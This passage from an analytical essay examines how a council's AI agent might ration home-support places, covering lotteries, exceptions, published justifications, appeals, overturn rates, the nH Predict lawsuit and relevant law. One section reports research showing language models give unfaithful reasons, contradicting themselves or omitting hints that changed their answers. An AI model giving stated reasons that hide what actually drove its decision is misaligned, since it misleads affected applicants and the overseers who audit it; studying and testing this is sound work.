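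People may also see a lottery as a refusal to decide. Some institutions have still used lotteries to allocate places at public schools and medical schools, and COVID-19 treatments. In the kidney experiments, many participants chose a coin flip when they could. This doesn't show that people who lose a draw accept the result. The council's best reply to a losing applicant is that it ranked everyone first, that it could not tell the last few apart, and that no official's preferences decided between them. This reply is credible only if outsiders can verify the draw. With a lottery, the council can also learn how much the support helps by comparing similar people who did and did not get it.

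Lotteries are wrong where people are not competing. Jain and colleagues give the example of criminal trials, where a court must judge each defendant separately. The same is true of a benefit the law promises to everyone who meets a standard. A service also should not draw lots when a short phone call would settle the question.

### Cases that the rule did not foresee

A rule can also fail someone who is far from the cut-off. Suppose an applicant looks after her disabled adult son. The panel's target counts the gain to anyone who cares for an applicant, but nobody thought about people the applicant cares for. The agent should refer the case to the named professional who can grant exceptions, rather than ignore the son or settle the question by analogy.

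Language models rarely express indecision, so the service can't rely on the agent to report that it is unsure. It can require the agent to list every fact in the letter that bears on need, with the written rule that covers it, and refer any case where a fact has no rule. It can also reword each case and refer those whose result changes.

A separate program should check whether each applicant resembles earlier ones. In the Swiss data, every retrained version of a model wrongly gave one person a very high score and another a very low one. A statistical test for unusual cases picked out both people. Jain and colleagues would hold a lottery with equal odds among such people for any places that strict ranking would have given them. When the service can afford it, having a caseworker find out more is better than a lottery. At the setting Jain and colleagues used, their test flagged about 20% of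 people, which would be 80 home-support applicants a month, so the service would have to choose a setting that its staff could handle.

The service also needs places for exceptions. It could reserve three of its 100 places each month, so that an exception does not displace someone already promised support, and put any unused places into the lottery.

Exceptions turn into an unpublished second rule when staff keep granting them for the same reason without recording it. NICE's manual requires any departure from equal weighting to be supported by "reason, coherence, and available evidence." The home-support service could record the reason for each exception and send the panel any reason that comes up three times. The panel would then either add that reason to the written rule, so that it applies to every applicant, or tell staff to stop using it.

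A service should also monitor its exceptions as a whole. NICE tracks the average severity weight across its decisions and has said it would investigate if the figure fell below 1.10 for two quarters in a row. A service concerned about granting too many exceptions would also set an upper threshold for investigation. It should also check who receives them. If applicants referred by one hospital receive exceptions three times as often as others with similar needs, the service is in practice favoring that hospital's patients, and the panel should find out why.

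## Publishing the limit and the reasons for it

Once the home-support service has settled its target, cut-off and exceptions, it has to tell people about them. Public bodies often promise "transparency", but the word covers several kinds of information. The case of the man with no carer who lost the last place is an example.

An applicant who is refused a place might want to know the rule, which is that the service gives 100 places a month to the applicants who, together with their carers, would gain the most health over a year. He might want to know how the agent reached his result, which it did by reading his referral letter, estimating his gain at 0.16 QALY and ranking him 101st. Or he might want to know why the result is right, meaning why a carer's gain should count at all and why the council pays for only 100 places.

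Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. NHS Blood and Transplant described the inputs of its liver score, but patients could not learn from that description why the score counted only the first five years of benefit. A council could also publish its whole rule without justifying it.

### Explanation and justification

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) use the philosophical distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favor of the act. In their example, John donates blood because he wants the blood service to test him for a disease. His reason explains what he did but does not justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

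Programs that explain other software are meant to supply something like a motivating reason. When a complex model refuses a loan applicant, for example, a well-known program called LIME builds a much simpler model that gives the same answer in that case, then reports the simple model's weights as the explanation. The applicant might learn that a higher income would have brought approval. Babic and colleagues call this a rationalization. The simple model matches the complex one in that case but can't match it everywhere, so the next applicant may get different weights, and neither set shows how the complex model works.

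*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can improve users' understanding of a system and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. That is a good reason to give them to a doctor who must decide when to distrust a tool. They help a refused applicant less, because they don't show whether it was fair to count income.

Babic and colleagues think that people refused a scarce good are entitled to a justification. They compare this with an appeal court, which reviews the reasons in a trial judge's ruling, not the judge's private motives. Knowing exactly how a system works would not be enough. If an organ program openly reduced the chances of patients who drive red sports cars, everyone would understand the rule and reject it. A stated justification gives critics reasons they can challenge, makes the institution think about its decision,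 and shows respect for the person who loses. Babic and colleagues admit that justifications can be used just to placate people, and they doubt that machines should write them, because machines are poor at choosing between competing values.

Some philosophers go further and argue that a system's inner workings are irrelevant if there is a good justification, which they would let a second AI write. On this view, a decision is fair if the person who makes it relies on sound reasons and applies them consistently, even if the algorithm that advised them worked in some other way.

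This is plausible when an algorithm only advises, because a caseworker who checks its recommendation against the written rule has reasons of their own. But the home-support agent admits people in clear cases by itself, so no human has reasons for those decisions. A second AI could also write a plausible justification for almost any result. It could tell one applicant that a gain of 0.15 QALY was too small and convince another with the same gain that they deserved a place. Only someone who compared the two letters would notice the problem. Defenders of this view accept that someone must audit the justifications for consistency. An auditor needs to know how the model treated many different people, but may not need to see inside it.

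### What makes a government's explanation a good one

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk judges explanations by what they enable citizens to do. A popular kind, the counterfactual explanation, tells people what would have changed their result. It can help someone plan, but it also gives the state power over that person. If a child-protection algorithm advised parents to move house or get mental health treatment in order to keep their child, they would have little choice but to obey, and no way to judge whether the advice made sense.

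In home support, such advice would often be perverse, because the man could get a place by becoming more ill or by finding a relative to care for him until they were exhausted.

Pamuk sees a different problem with publishing a model's technical details. Most people can't interpret them, so power passes to experts, who often work for the company that built the system. Pamuk proposes that governments offer a "system-level justification" that the public can understand. It would explain why officials chose the system's goal, how well the system achieves it, and who gains and loses.

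Pamuk's best example comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the British government canceled school-leaving exams and used an algorithm to predict grades from each school's past results and its teachers' ranking of students. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Telling one of them to aim for a higher rank would have hidden this pattern. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to those of earlier years, so the public could connect its choices with the outcome. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator resigned, although Pamuk says the algorithm was legal.

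Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, was unusually open about a tool that helps its staff decide which reports of child mistreatment to investigate. The county released much of its data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased, and Pamuk argues that officials never publicly defended the trade-offs behind it to the families most affected.

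Pamuk makes a good case that the public needs to see the whole pattern. But the exam protests are less encouraging for a small service, because a very large number of families got bad news on the same day. The 300 people refused home support each month may never meet one another, and many are too ill to protest. The man also needs an individual notice, because he can't learn from a justification of the whole system whether his referral letter was wrong about his health.

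### Whether accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors often have to use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure how lithium steadies mood. Explanations can also mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that testing an AI system's accuracy matters more than explaining it, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler can lead to deaths.

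Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) reply in *"Just" accuracy?* that allocating scarce resources is different. They accept that accuracy helps to get the most benefit from each organ. But a person the system passes over may die, and fair procedure requires that someone be able to explain the decision. In liver allocation, their example, an older score used in many countries has only three inputs. The British score has 28, but experts can still see how much each one counts. They can't see this with neural networks, which may predict better, so a proxy for ethnicity or address could affect the result without anyone noticing.

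The contrast between treatment and allocation is sound. A patient who takes lithium wants the result that the trials measured. Two patients who compete for a liver may both accept that a model's predictions are accurate and still disagree about whether it should predict survival over five years or over 20, and testing its accuracy cannot settle that disagreement. London's position allows for this, because it limits each system to the tasks it has been tested for. Showing that a model accurately predicts who will die under existing care does not show that it is fit to decide who gets more care.

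Rueda and colleagues are less convincing when they say that explainability is needed to prevent bias. Researchers had to check results to find both the bias in the American hospital software and the liver score's flaw with cancer patients, even though experts could read the liver score. Readable weights make such checks easier but don't replace them.

Rueda and colleagues concede that an opaque system can be acceptable in some circumstances. The institution would have to explain why it adopted the system, what precautions it took against bias and which ethical criteria guide the distribution. They also cite evidence that the public may give up some interpretability for accuracy. In one study, people who had to choose did so when the system allocated scarce medical treatments. In another, most members of two citizens' juries did so for kidney transplants, though they valued explanations more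 in criminal justice.

The reply therefore shows that refused people are owed reasons, but not that those reasons must describe the model's calculations. The case for requiring a readable model is strongest when no human makes the decision. In a review of the debate, Blackman similarly advises against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all unexplainable medical AI.

An operator can also work out how much health benefit would be lost by using a readable model. Suppose an opaque model would pick 100 people a month who gain an average of 0.30 QALY, and a published formula would pick 100 who gain 0.29. Using the formula would lose one QALY a month. A panel might well accept that loss for a rule that applicants can check. It should first find out whether there is any loss, since Rueda and colleagues point to medical systems that are both accurate and explainable.

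### When a model's stated reasons are not the real ones

Unlike a liver score, a language model can write out reasons for its answer. Researchers call these reasons faithful if they reflect what produced the answer, but they are often unfaithful.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. In one pair, the questions were whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both. Its reason in one answer was that the river is in India, in the northern hemisphere, and so can't be south of a salt flat in Argentina. In the other answer, its reason was that places so far apart are not north or south of each other in any meaningful way. In other cases, models changed the facts between answers,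 for example by giving the same movie different release dates.

Either argument about the river would persuade a reader who saw only that one, as a refused applicant would. GPT-4o-mini systematically contradicted itself in this way on 13.49% of the pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason at length, did so on only 0.04%, or two pairs. Both models are now old. The low rate is encouraging, but the test detects only reasoning that ends in contradictory answers, so a model could pass it and still leave a fact that influenced its decision out of its explanation.

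*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested for such omissions by adding hints to 498 multiple-choice questions and giving them to 12 openly available reasoning models. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. The average was 53.9% for hints that tested sycophancy, the tendency to go along with someone else's opinion. How the developer had trained the model mattered more than its size.

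Young also counted keywords that acknowledged a hint. These appeared in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, which are what an applicant would normally see. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment. They may instead leave it out because final answers are short. In either case, a notice written by an agent would have the same gap between the agent's reasoning and what the applicant reads.

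Researchers dispute how to measure faithfulness. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That is a fair objection to using these rates to measure whether the reasoning affected the answer, but it is less relevant to a public notice, because a true but incomplete reason can still mislead an applicant. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) still summarizes the research as showing that reasoning models are more faithful than other models but far from perfect.

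The gap also appears in decisions about people. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), language models that advised on immigration generated statements that gender should not matter, but their choices slightly favored women. The models included GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so the result is a reason to test newer agents but doesn't measure their bias.

An operator should check an agent's reasons against its behavior before publishing them. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) does this for medical questions by deleting the text that a model cites and seeing whether its answer changes. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for facts that significantly change a model's decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions but that the model never mentions.

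Suppose the agent writes in its draft notice that the man was refused because his risk of falling is low. The service could raise that risk in his letter and run the case again. If he still ranked 101st, the draft would be wrong. However, a single test can mislead when an applicant has two conditions and either would be enough for a place. Deleting one changes nothing, although both are good reasons, so the service would also need to delete them together.

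Statements about what would have changed a result need a separate check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model may be good at citing the facts behind its answer and poor at identifying what would alter it, or the reverse. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), which covers alerts about possible money laundering, adding checks raised the share of proposed changes that reversed the decision from 41% to 58%, though about four in ten still failed. A score for whether the model's reasons depended on the evidence it cited rose from 0.57 to 0.76.

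It is safest not to publish the agent's own account. If the service uses a written formula to weigh the facts that the agent records, it can fill in each notice from the formula and those facts. Staff then only have to check whether the agent read the letter correctly.

### What to publish

The home-support service could keep a public page with the following entries, whose figures are invented.

| Item | Example |
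|---|---|
| Aim | Help people live safely at home; approved by the council |
| Target | The applicant's and carer's gain in health over a year, counted equally |
| Cut-off | 100 places a month; last month 300 people were refused, and the smallest gain admitted was 0.18 QALY |
| Alternatives rejected | Own gain only, gain over three months, current health and hospital costs, with the panel's reasons |
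| Expected losers | People without carers; in a trial on 400 past referrals, 14 of them would have had a place under "own gain only" |
| Exceptions | Three places held back each month; two used last month, with the reasons |
| Version history | Each change to the model, instructions or formula, and how many of 400 test cases it changed |
| Individual notices | The standard letter, and how often the reasons in a sample of letters passed a check |

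Officials will probably be most reluctant to publish which groups they expect to lose out. The British government withheld its own assessment of the higher NICE threshold. But without this entry, people who live alone would have to work out the pattern from individual refusals. The rejected alternatives matter for a similar reason, because a critic can't easily argue that the panel chose badly without knowing its other options.

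The version history is easy to neglect. In *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment*, a report commissioned by NICE, Hill, Pulsford and colleagues (2026) explain that a supplier can change a system's model, prompts, data sources or safeguards without clearly labeling a new version. The evidence for the old system may then no longer apply, even though the product has the same name. They recommend tying NICE's guidance to a specific version and configuration, and deciding beforehand which changes should trigger a review. They expect better disclosure to be fairly easy to introduce, but think tying guidance to versions needs a pilot first. A single council has an easier task, because it can rerun the same 400 test cases after every change and publish any changes in the results.

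### A sample notice

The service might write to the man as follows.

> We are sorry that we cannot offer you a home support place this month. We had 100 places, and 400 people needed one. We offer places to the people who would gain the most health over a year, and we also count the health of anyone who looks after them. We estimate that you would gain the equivalent of 58 days in full health. Everyone who received a place had a total of at least 66 days. An AI system took these facts from your referral letter: you live alone, you can walk indoors without help, you fell once last year, and nobody looks after you. Please tell us if anything is wrong or missing. You would have had a place if we had counted only applicants' own health. A panel that included applicants and carers decided to count carers too, because caring for someone can damage the carer's health. The panel knew that some people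 without a carer would lose out. Our estimates are not exact, and yours was close to the limit. Helen Marsh, a caseworker, reviewed your case and agreed with the result, but she can change it. You can call her on [number] by [date] to correct a fact or challenge the decision. You can also apply again next month.

The letter gives the rule, the man's result and the main reason for the rule, and it acknowledges the strongest objection he could make. It doesn't advise him to change anything about his life. The figures come from the service's records, and someone has rerun the ranking to confirm that he would have had a place under another target. If Helen Marsh had not really reviewed the case, or could not change the result, including the last paragraph would be worse than omitting it.

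The letter gives the lowest successful total but nothing else about the person who received that place. In a small town, even a mention of her carer might identify her. The law may entitle the man to more information, but the service should tell him this much without being asked.

### Gaming, trade secrets and overload

People who know the rule may try to exploit it. A family could exaggerate a carer's strain, and doctors could learn which phrases in a referral letter raise the score. Some of this already happens even when the rule is secret, because hospital staff who refer many patients learn what works. Publishing the rule gives the same knowledge to applicants whose doctors rarely write such letters.

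Publishing the reasons still has a drawback. If every letter describes a crisis, letters will no longer help the service tell applicants apart. The service could send assessors to check a random sample, and rely more on facts that are hard to fake, such as whether someone needs help to get out of bed. If particular phrases sway the agent, the service need not publish them, but it should fix the fault, because a letter's writing style should not affect the decision. Secrecy is easier to defend in a system that detects fraud, because someone who knows the exact warning signs can avoid them and keep cheating. Even there, the operator can publish the aim, the error rates and the groups most often wrongly flagged.

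Suppliers may greatly overstate what trade secrecy protects. The aim, target, cut-off and exceptions are the council's policy and contain none of the supplier's code. The results of tests that compare the agent's choices with the authorized rule don't contain any either. The supplier can keep its code private as long as the contract lets an independent auditor test the system. Without such terms, outsiders may have to sue for the records, as they have over Medicare's AI pilot.

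The objection that disclosure overloads people is partly right. Pamuk observes that technical disclosure can give people a mass of detail without the help they need to interpret it. A 200-page file would not have helped the man understand why he lost his place. The service can give him the letter, put the table on a public page and keep the full test results for auditors and anyone else who asks. The letter and table should begin with the factor that decides the most cases. For the liver score, the five-year limit should have come before the 28 inputs.

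## Appeals and correction

The man who lost the last home-support place could make either of two complaints when he calls Helen Marsh. He could say that the service misapplied its rule to him, because he fell three times last year and the agent recorded only one fall. Or he could accept every fact in the letter and object that the rule is wrong, because counting carers' health puts people who live alone at a disadvantage.

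Marsh can check the man's falls with his doctor, correct the record and run the ranking again. She has no authority to change the target, because a panel chose it. If she agreed with his objection to the target and quietly gave him a place, she would not help the other applicants who have no carer and never phoned.

### Why many systems hear only one complaint

Many automated systems let applicants appeal their own result but not the rule that produced it. These appeals cost less to run because a successful one changes a single person's result, while a successful challenge to the rule could change thousands and exceed the budget. The staff who hear appeals usually have to apply the rule themselves, and applicants who win have little reason to keep challenging it.

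The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes four levels of appeal in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. A patient goes first to an independent review organization, then back to it for reconsideration, then to an administrative law judge, and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. Each level considers whether the plan should cover the patient's care, so a patient can win without anyone examining how the insurer reached its refusal.

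An appeal on the facts can also fail when the answers on a form are accurate but the form itself is flawed. The American assessor who recorded no foot problems for an amputee had accurately answered the question on the form, so a reviewer who could only check the answers would have found nothing to correct.

### How NICE hears challenges

NICE's appeals are closer to the second kind, because each recommendation covers a whole class of patients. Only consultees may appeal. These are the organizations that take part in an evaluation, such as the manufacturer and patient groups. According to NICE's *Changes to appeal period for technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeals*, they can argue that NICE acted unfairly, that it exceeded its powers, or that its recommendation is unreasonable in light of the evidence. They have had 15 working days to appeal, and NICE has consulted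 on changing that period.

A senior board member first decides whether each point falls within one of these grounds and is what NICE calls "arguable". Points that pass go to a panel. NICE recruits the panel's members openly, with the health secretary's approval, and they must declare conflicts of interest. NICE's *Making an appeal* says that the panel will not rehear the evidence, and that nobody can appeal against a draft or the scope of an evaluation.

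NICE's template for appeal letters describes an "unreasonable" conclusion as one "obviously and unarguably wrong, illogical, or so absurd" that no reasonable committee could have reached it. A patient group that thinks the committee gave too little weight to fatigue will therefore lose, even if most people would agree with it. There is a case for such a strict test, because a second committee that simply weighed the evidence again would have no better claim to be right than the first, and each appeal can delay a decision that other patients are waiting for. But appeals then mainly protect against unfair or irrational decisions and do little to correct poor judgments. They also cannot change the cost-effectiveness threshold, which ministers set.

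NICE's narrow grounds for appeal make sense partly because consultees can comment on drafts well before an appeal. The people whom the home-support agent ranks see no draft, so an operator that adopted the same grounds would be copying only the last stage of NICE's process.

### Contesting AI inputs before a decision

If an agency uses a language model to search for trials, extract their results or build part of an economic model, a mistake could shape a committee's discussion without anyone outside the agency knowing that software had made it. By the appeal stage, a challenger would have to show that the whole recommendation was unreasonable.

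*Pre-deliberative contestability for AI in health technology assessment*, a review presented in November 2026, examined 29 laws, standards and sets of guidance against seven aspects of governance. It rated each aspect as ready to implement, stated without a way to implement it, or absent. None of the 29 covered all seven. Privacy law, rules on automated administration, and health technology assessment (HTA) procedures for other kinds of evidence all included ways to contest a decision. For AI used in HTA, the documents stated the principle but gave no procedure.

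The researchers' plan for early challenges to AI-derived inputs would fill this gap. They base it on accountability for reasonableness and would require more where the risk is greater. A trial could track who uses it, because drug companies can pay analysts to examine a model's output, while a small charity may not have anyone to read it. An agency could reduce the imbalance by funding some technical help for patient groups.

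The idea also suits the home-support panel. Suppose the panel asks an AI system to estimate how much support reduces falls, and the estimate comes from trials that excluded people with dementia. A carers' group could point this out in a two-week comment period before the panel fixes the target. If the group learned of it only afterwards, it would have to persuade the panel to reopen the decision.

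### What overturn rates leave out

The overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, does not measure how often a system is wrong, though operators and critics often cite it as if it did. Suppose a service refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal and 80 win. A critic might say the system is wrong 80% of the time, and the operator might reply that only 80 of its 1,000 refusals, or 8%, were mistakes. But nobody has checked the other 900 refusals, so the error rate could be anywhere from 8%, if all of those were right, to 98%, if all were wrong.

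People who appeal are a poor guide to those who don't, because they may have stronger cases, a doctor willing to write letters, or a relative who knows the system. The overturn rate can also fall as a service improves. If 80 of 100 appeals succeeded, and a simpler form then led 300 people to appeal and 150 of them won, the rate would fall from 80% to 50%, although the service had corrected almost twice as many mistakes.

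To find the error rate, the service has to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. The estimate is then

wrong refusals ≈ successful appeals + unappealed refusals × share of the sample found wrong

Suppose reviewers examine 100 of the 900 and find 15 wrong. The estimate is 80 + 900 × 0.15 = 215 wrong refusals, or 21.5%. A sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about 6.6 percentage points on the 15%, so the true total is probably between 156 and 274. Reviewing 400 cases would narrow the margin to about 2.6 points. Reviewers should not know how each case was decided, so the service should include some approvals in the sample. Reviewing these would also show how often it gives places by mistake. Anyone in the sample whom the service wrongly refused should get the same remedy as a person who appealed.

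The inspector general of the US health department did a similar review of Medicare Advantage, but sampled from all refusals, not only unappealed ones. Mondaq's *HHS OIG Report on Prior Authorizations Under Medicare Advantage* reports that investigators randomly selected 250 refusals of prior authorization (approval before treatment) that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Of the 247 they could use, 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. The Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* reports a projection of 1,631 wrongful refusals by those insurers that week, or nearly 85,000 over a year at the same rate.

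KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that in 2019, the same year as the audit, patients or their doctors appealed 7.5% of refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed more than 80% of those appealed. Insurers therefore reversed six or seven of every 100 refusals, while the audit suggests that about 13 broke Medicare's rules. Even if every reversed refusal was among those 13, about six wrongful refusals were never reversed. The audit's margin of error is roughly four points and it covered fewer insurers, so the true number could be much lower or higher.

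KFF points out that some first requests lacked documents that the patient supplied later, so a refusal could be correct when the insurer made it and still deserve reversal. The gap between 80% and 13% therefore does not mean that appeal reviewers were too generous.

HHS OIG (2022) attributed wrongful refusals to insurers' use of clinical criteria that are not in Medicare's rules, demands for unnecessary documents, and errors by staff and systems. An ordinary appeal can correct a staff error, but an insurer that applies the wrong criteria will keep refusing similar patients until someone makes it change the criteria.

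### Current figures for Medicare Advantage

In 2024, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total. KFF found that patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, leaving about 3.6 million unchallenged.

The HHS inspector general's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. The insurers refused 12% of requests overall, including 40% of those from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% of the rest.

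| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reversed per 100 refusals | Never appealed per 100 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 (KFF) | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9 | 88 or 89 |
| Skilled nursing admission, June 2024 (HHS OIG) | 18% | 95% | 17 | 82 |

The inspector general concluded that some patients had not received necessary care at first and that the unappealed refusals were a concern. That concern is reasonable because reviewers reversed 95% of appealed refusals, but this does not show that 95% of the unappealed ones were wrong. The office asked Medicare's administrators to collect data on each request and address problems in the first reviews. The administrators neither clearly accepted nor clearly rejected the advice.

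Success rates for appeals vary by service. ASHE, a society for hospital engineers, reported that insurers reversed 36% of appealed refusals for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports an overturn rate of 67% in Medicare Advantage for 2025. Those data cover only non-urgent requests to six large insurers, so the drop from 80.7% is not evidence that first decisions have improved. Insurers also do not have to publish how many appeals they received, so one that reports reversing 0% may have upheld every refusal or may have had no appeals.

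The same analysis found lower overturn rates in two other markets, 47% in Medicaid plans and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, but this does not happen in the other two markets. The inspector general has suggested that the automatic review makes Medicare Advantage insurers consider the first appeal more carefully. If so, a high overturn rate can partly reflect a good appeal system.

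### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known dispute about AI and refused care depends on such a rate. nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving the hospital by comparing them with similar earlier patients. In November 2023, patients and families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke a leg and ankle. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died.

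The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, regardless of what the treating physician advised, and threatened to fire employees who departed from its output. UnitedHealth denies this. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson says the tool is a guide for telling families and providers what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

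The 90% error rate often attributed to nH Predict comes, as Potter explains, from the complaint, which alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If those numbers are right, then out of 1,000 refusals, two people appealed and about 1.8 won, and we can infer almost nothing about the other 998. The inspector general's review did not examine nH Predict, but it gives firmer grounds for concern about naviHealth. It found that naviHealth refused 14% of requests for nursing admission, more than other contractors or insurers' own staff did, and lost 97% of the appeals.

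The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth sent a new refusal soon after a patient won an appeal, so the patient had to start again, and that it paid the few claims that got close to a final ruling. If this is true, an insurer could keep using a faulty method indefinitely by paying the most persistent patients before any authority rules on the method.

In February 2025, the court decided whether the case could proceed. Patients normally have to finish all four levels of appeal before they sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. The judge waived the requirement, reasoning that the alleged conduct would make the appeals futile and that patients who went without care had suffered harm that later payment could not undo. A judge has to assume at that stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether they were.

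Five of the seven claims failed because federal Medicare law overrides state law. The two that survived rest on UnitedHealth's contract, in which the company said that its clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions. The case is therefore now narrower than the public argument about it. The plaintiffs could win by showing that software made decisions the contract gave to clinicians, and the outcome may not depend on whether the software was accurate.

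In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* required the company to hand over documents about what nH Predict was for, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company's AI review board oversaw it. The company must also disclose how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommend care. The judge did not order it to release the source code or the data. The staff records are probably more useful than either for judging whether staff had to follow the tool, since they can show how managers treated people who disagreed with it.

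The order left open whether nH Predict decides coverage. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth again denied the central allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class, so the case does not yet formally cover other patients. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of December 31, 2026, for requesting certification and a trial-ready date of December 6, 2027. Both dates may be pushed back, since the court gave the plaintiffs' experts another month in a *Minute Entry* (2026) of September 1 and asked the parties to propose new dates for other steps.

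### What the law requires

In the United States, people can challenge a rationing rule itself in court, at least when a government body uses it. In K.W. v. Armstrong, adults with developmental disabilities challenged the formula that Idaho's Medicaid program used to set their care budgets. The state at first called the formula a trade secret. When the plaintiffs' lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union were able to inspect it, they found that officials had discarded about two-thirds of their records as faulty before building it. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. Idaho agreed to develop a new method in a settlement the next year. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but it shows that a state may have to defend its formula as well as the calculation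 in an individual case.

Under the EU's data protection law, someone subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means can generally contest the result, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice clarified what that person must be told, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which then decides what the customer may see.

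An explanation of that sort would help the man find a mistake about his falls. It would not tell him why carers count.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers "high-risk" uses, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits and health services. Under the Act as passed, the right takes effect on August 2, 2026. Its practical effect is less certain because it depends on the definition of high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that set that definition to as late as December 2027.

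Several US states have passed laws on health insurers' use of AI to refuse care. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make any decision to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas followed in September 2025 with a ban on using automated systems to make such refusals, even in part. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to personally review each refusal. These laws determine who makes the first decision, but they don't give patients a way to dispute the criteria the doctor applies. A doctor who signs hundreds of refusals a day could also nominally comply.

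State laws may also not cover the patients in the nH Predict case. The Minnesota court noted that federal standards for Medicare Advantage override state laws on those plans, except laws on licensing and solvency. But since 2024, according to KFF, federal rules have barred these insurers from using coverage criteria stricter than traditional Medicare's.

### Correcting a rule and helping those it harmed

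Changing a faulty rule helps future applicants, but people it has already turned away also need a remedy. American kidney transplantation provides an unusually complete example of one.

Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, and patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20 or below. For years, many laboratories used formulas that raised the estimate for Black patients. One common version multiplied it by about 1.16. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 got about 20.9 and could not yet start building up time, while a white patient with the same blood test, age and sex could. Because waiting time counts heavily in deciding who gets a kidney, the later start could disadvantage a patient for years.

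The national transplant network banned race-based formulas in 2022. The ban alone would have left Black patients already on the list with late start dates, so from January 2023 the network gave hospitals a year to identify those whom the old formula had delayed, inform them and apply to have their waiting time restored. The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024 more than 14,300 patients had received credit for an average of two more years of waiting.

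The remedy did not depend on anyone appealing. That matters because a patient could hardly have known that a multiplier in a laboratory's software had deprived them of two years' credit on the waiting list, and an appeal would have shown that the laboratory had applied its formula correctly. The remedy also restored that credit, whereas money would not have moved patients up the list.

The correction could not help everyone. Some patients had already died. Others lacked the old test results that hospitals needed to show when they would have qualified, and these were often the people with the worst access to care. Restoring waiting time to some patients also moved others down the list, since the number of kidneys stayed the same. Those others had done nothing wrong, but part of their advantage had come from an error, and keeping it would have left the patients whom the formula had delayed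 at a disadvantage.

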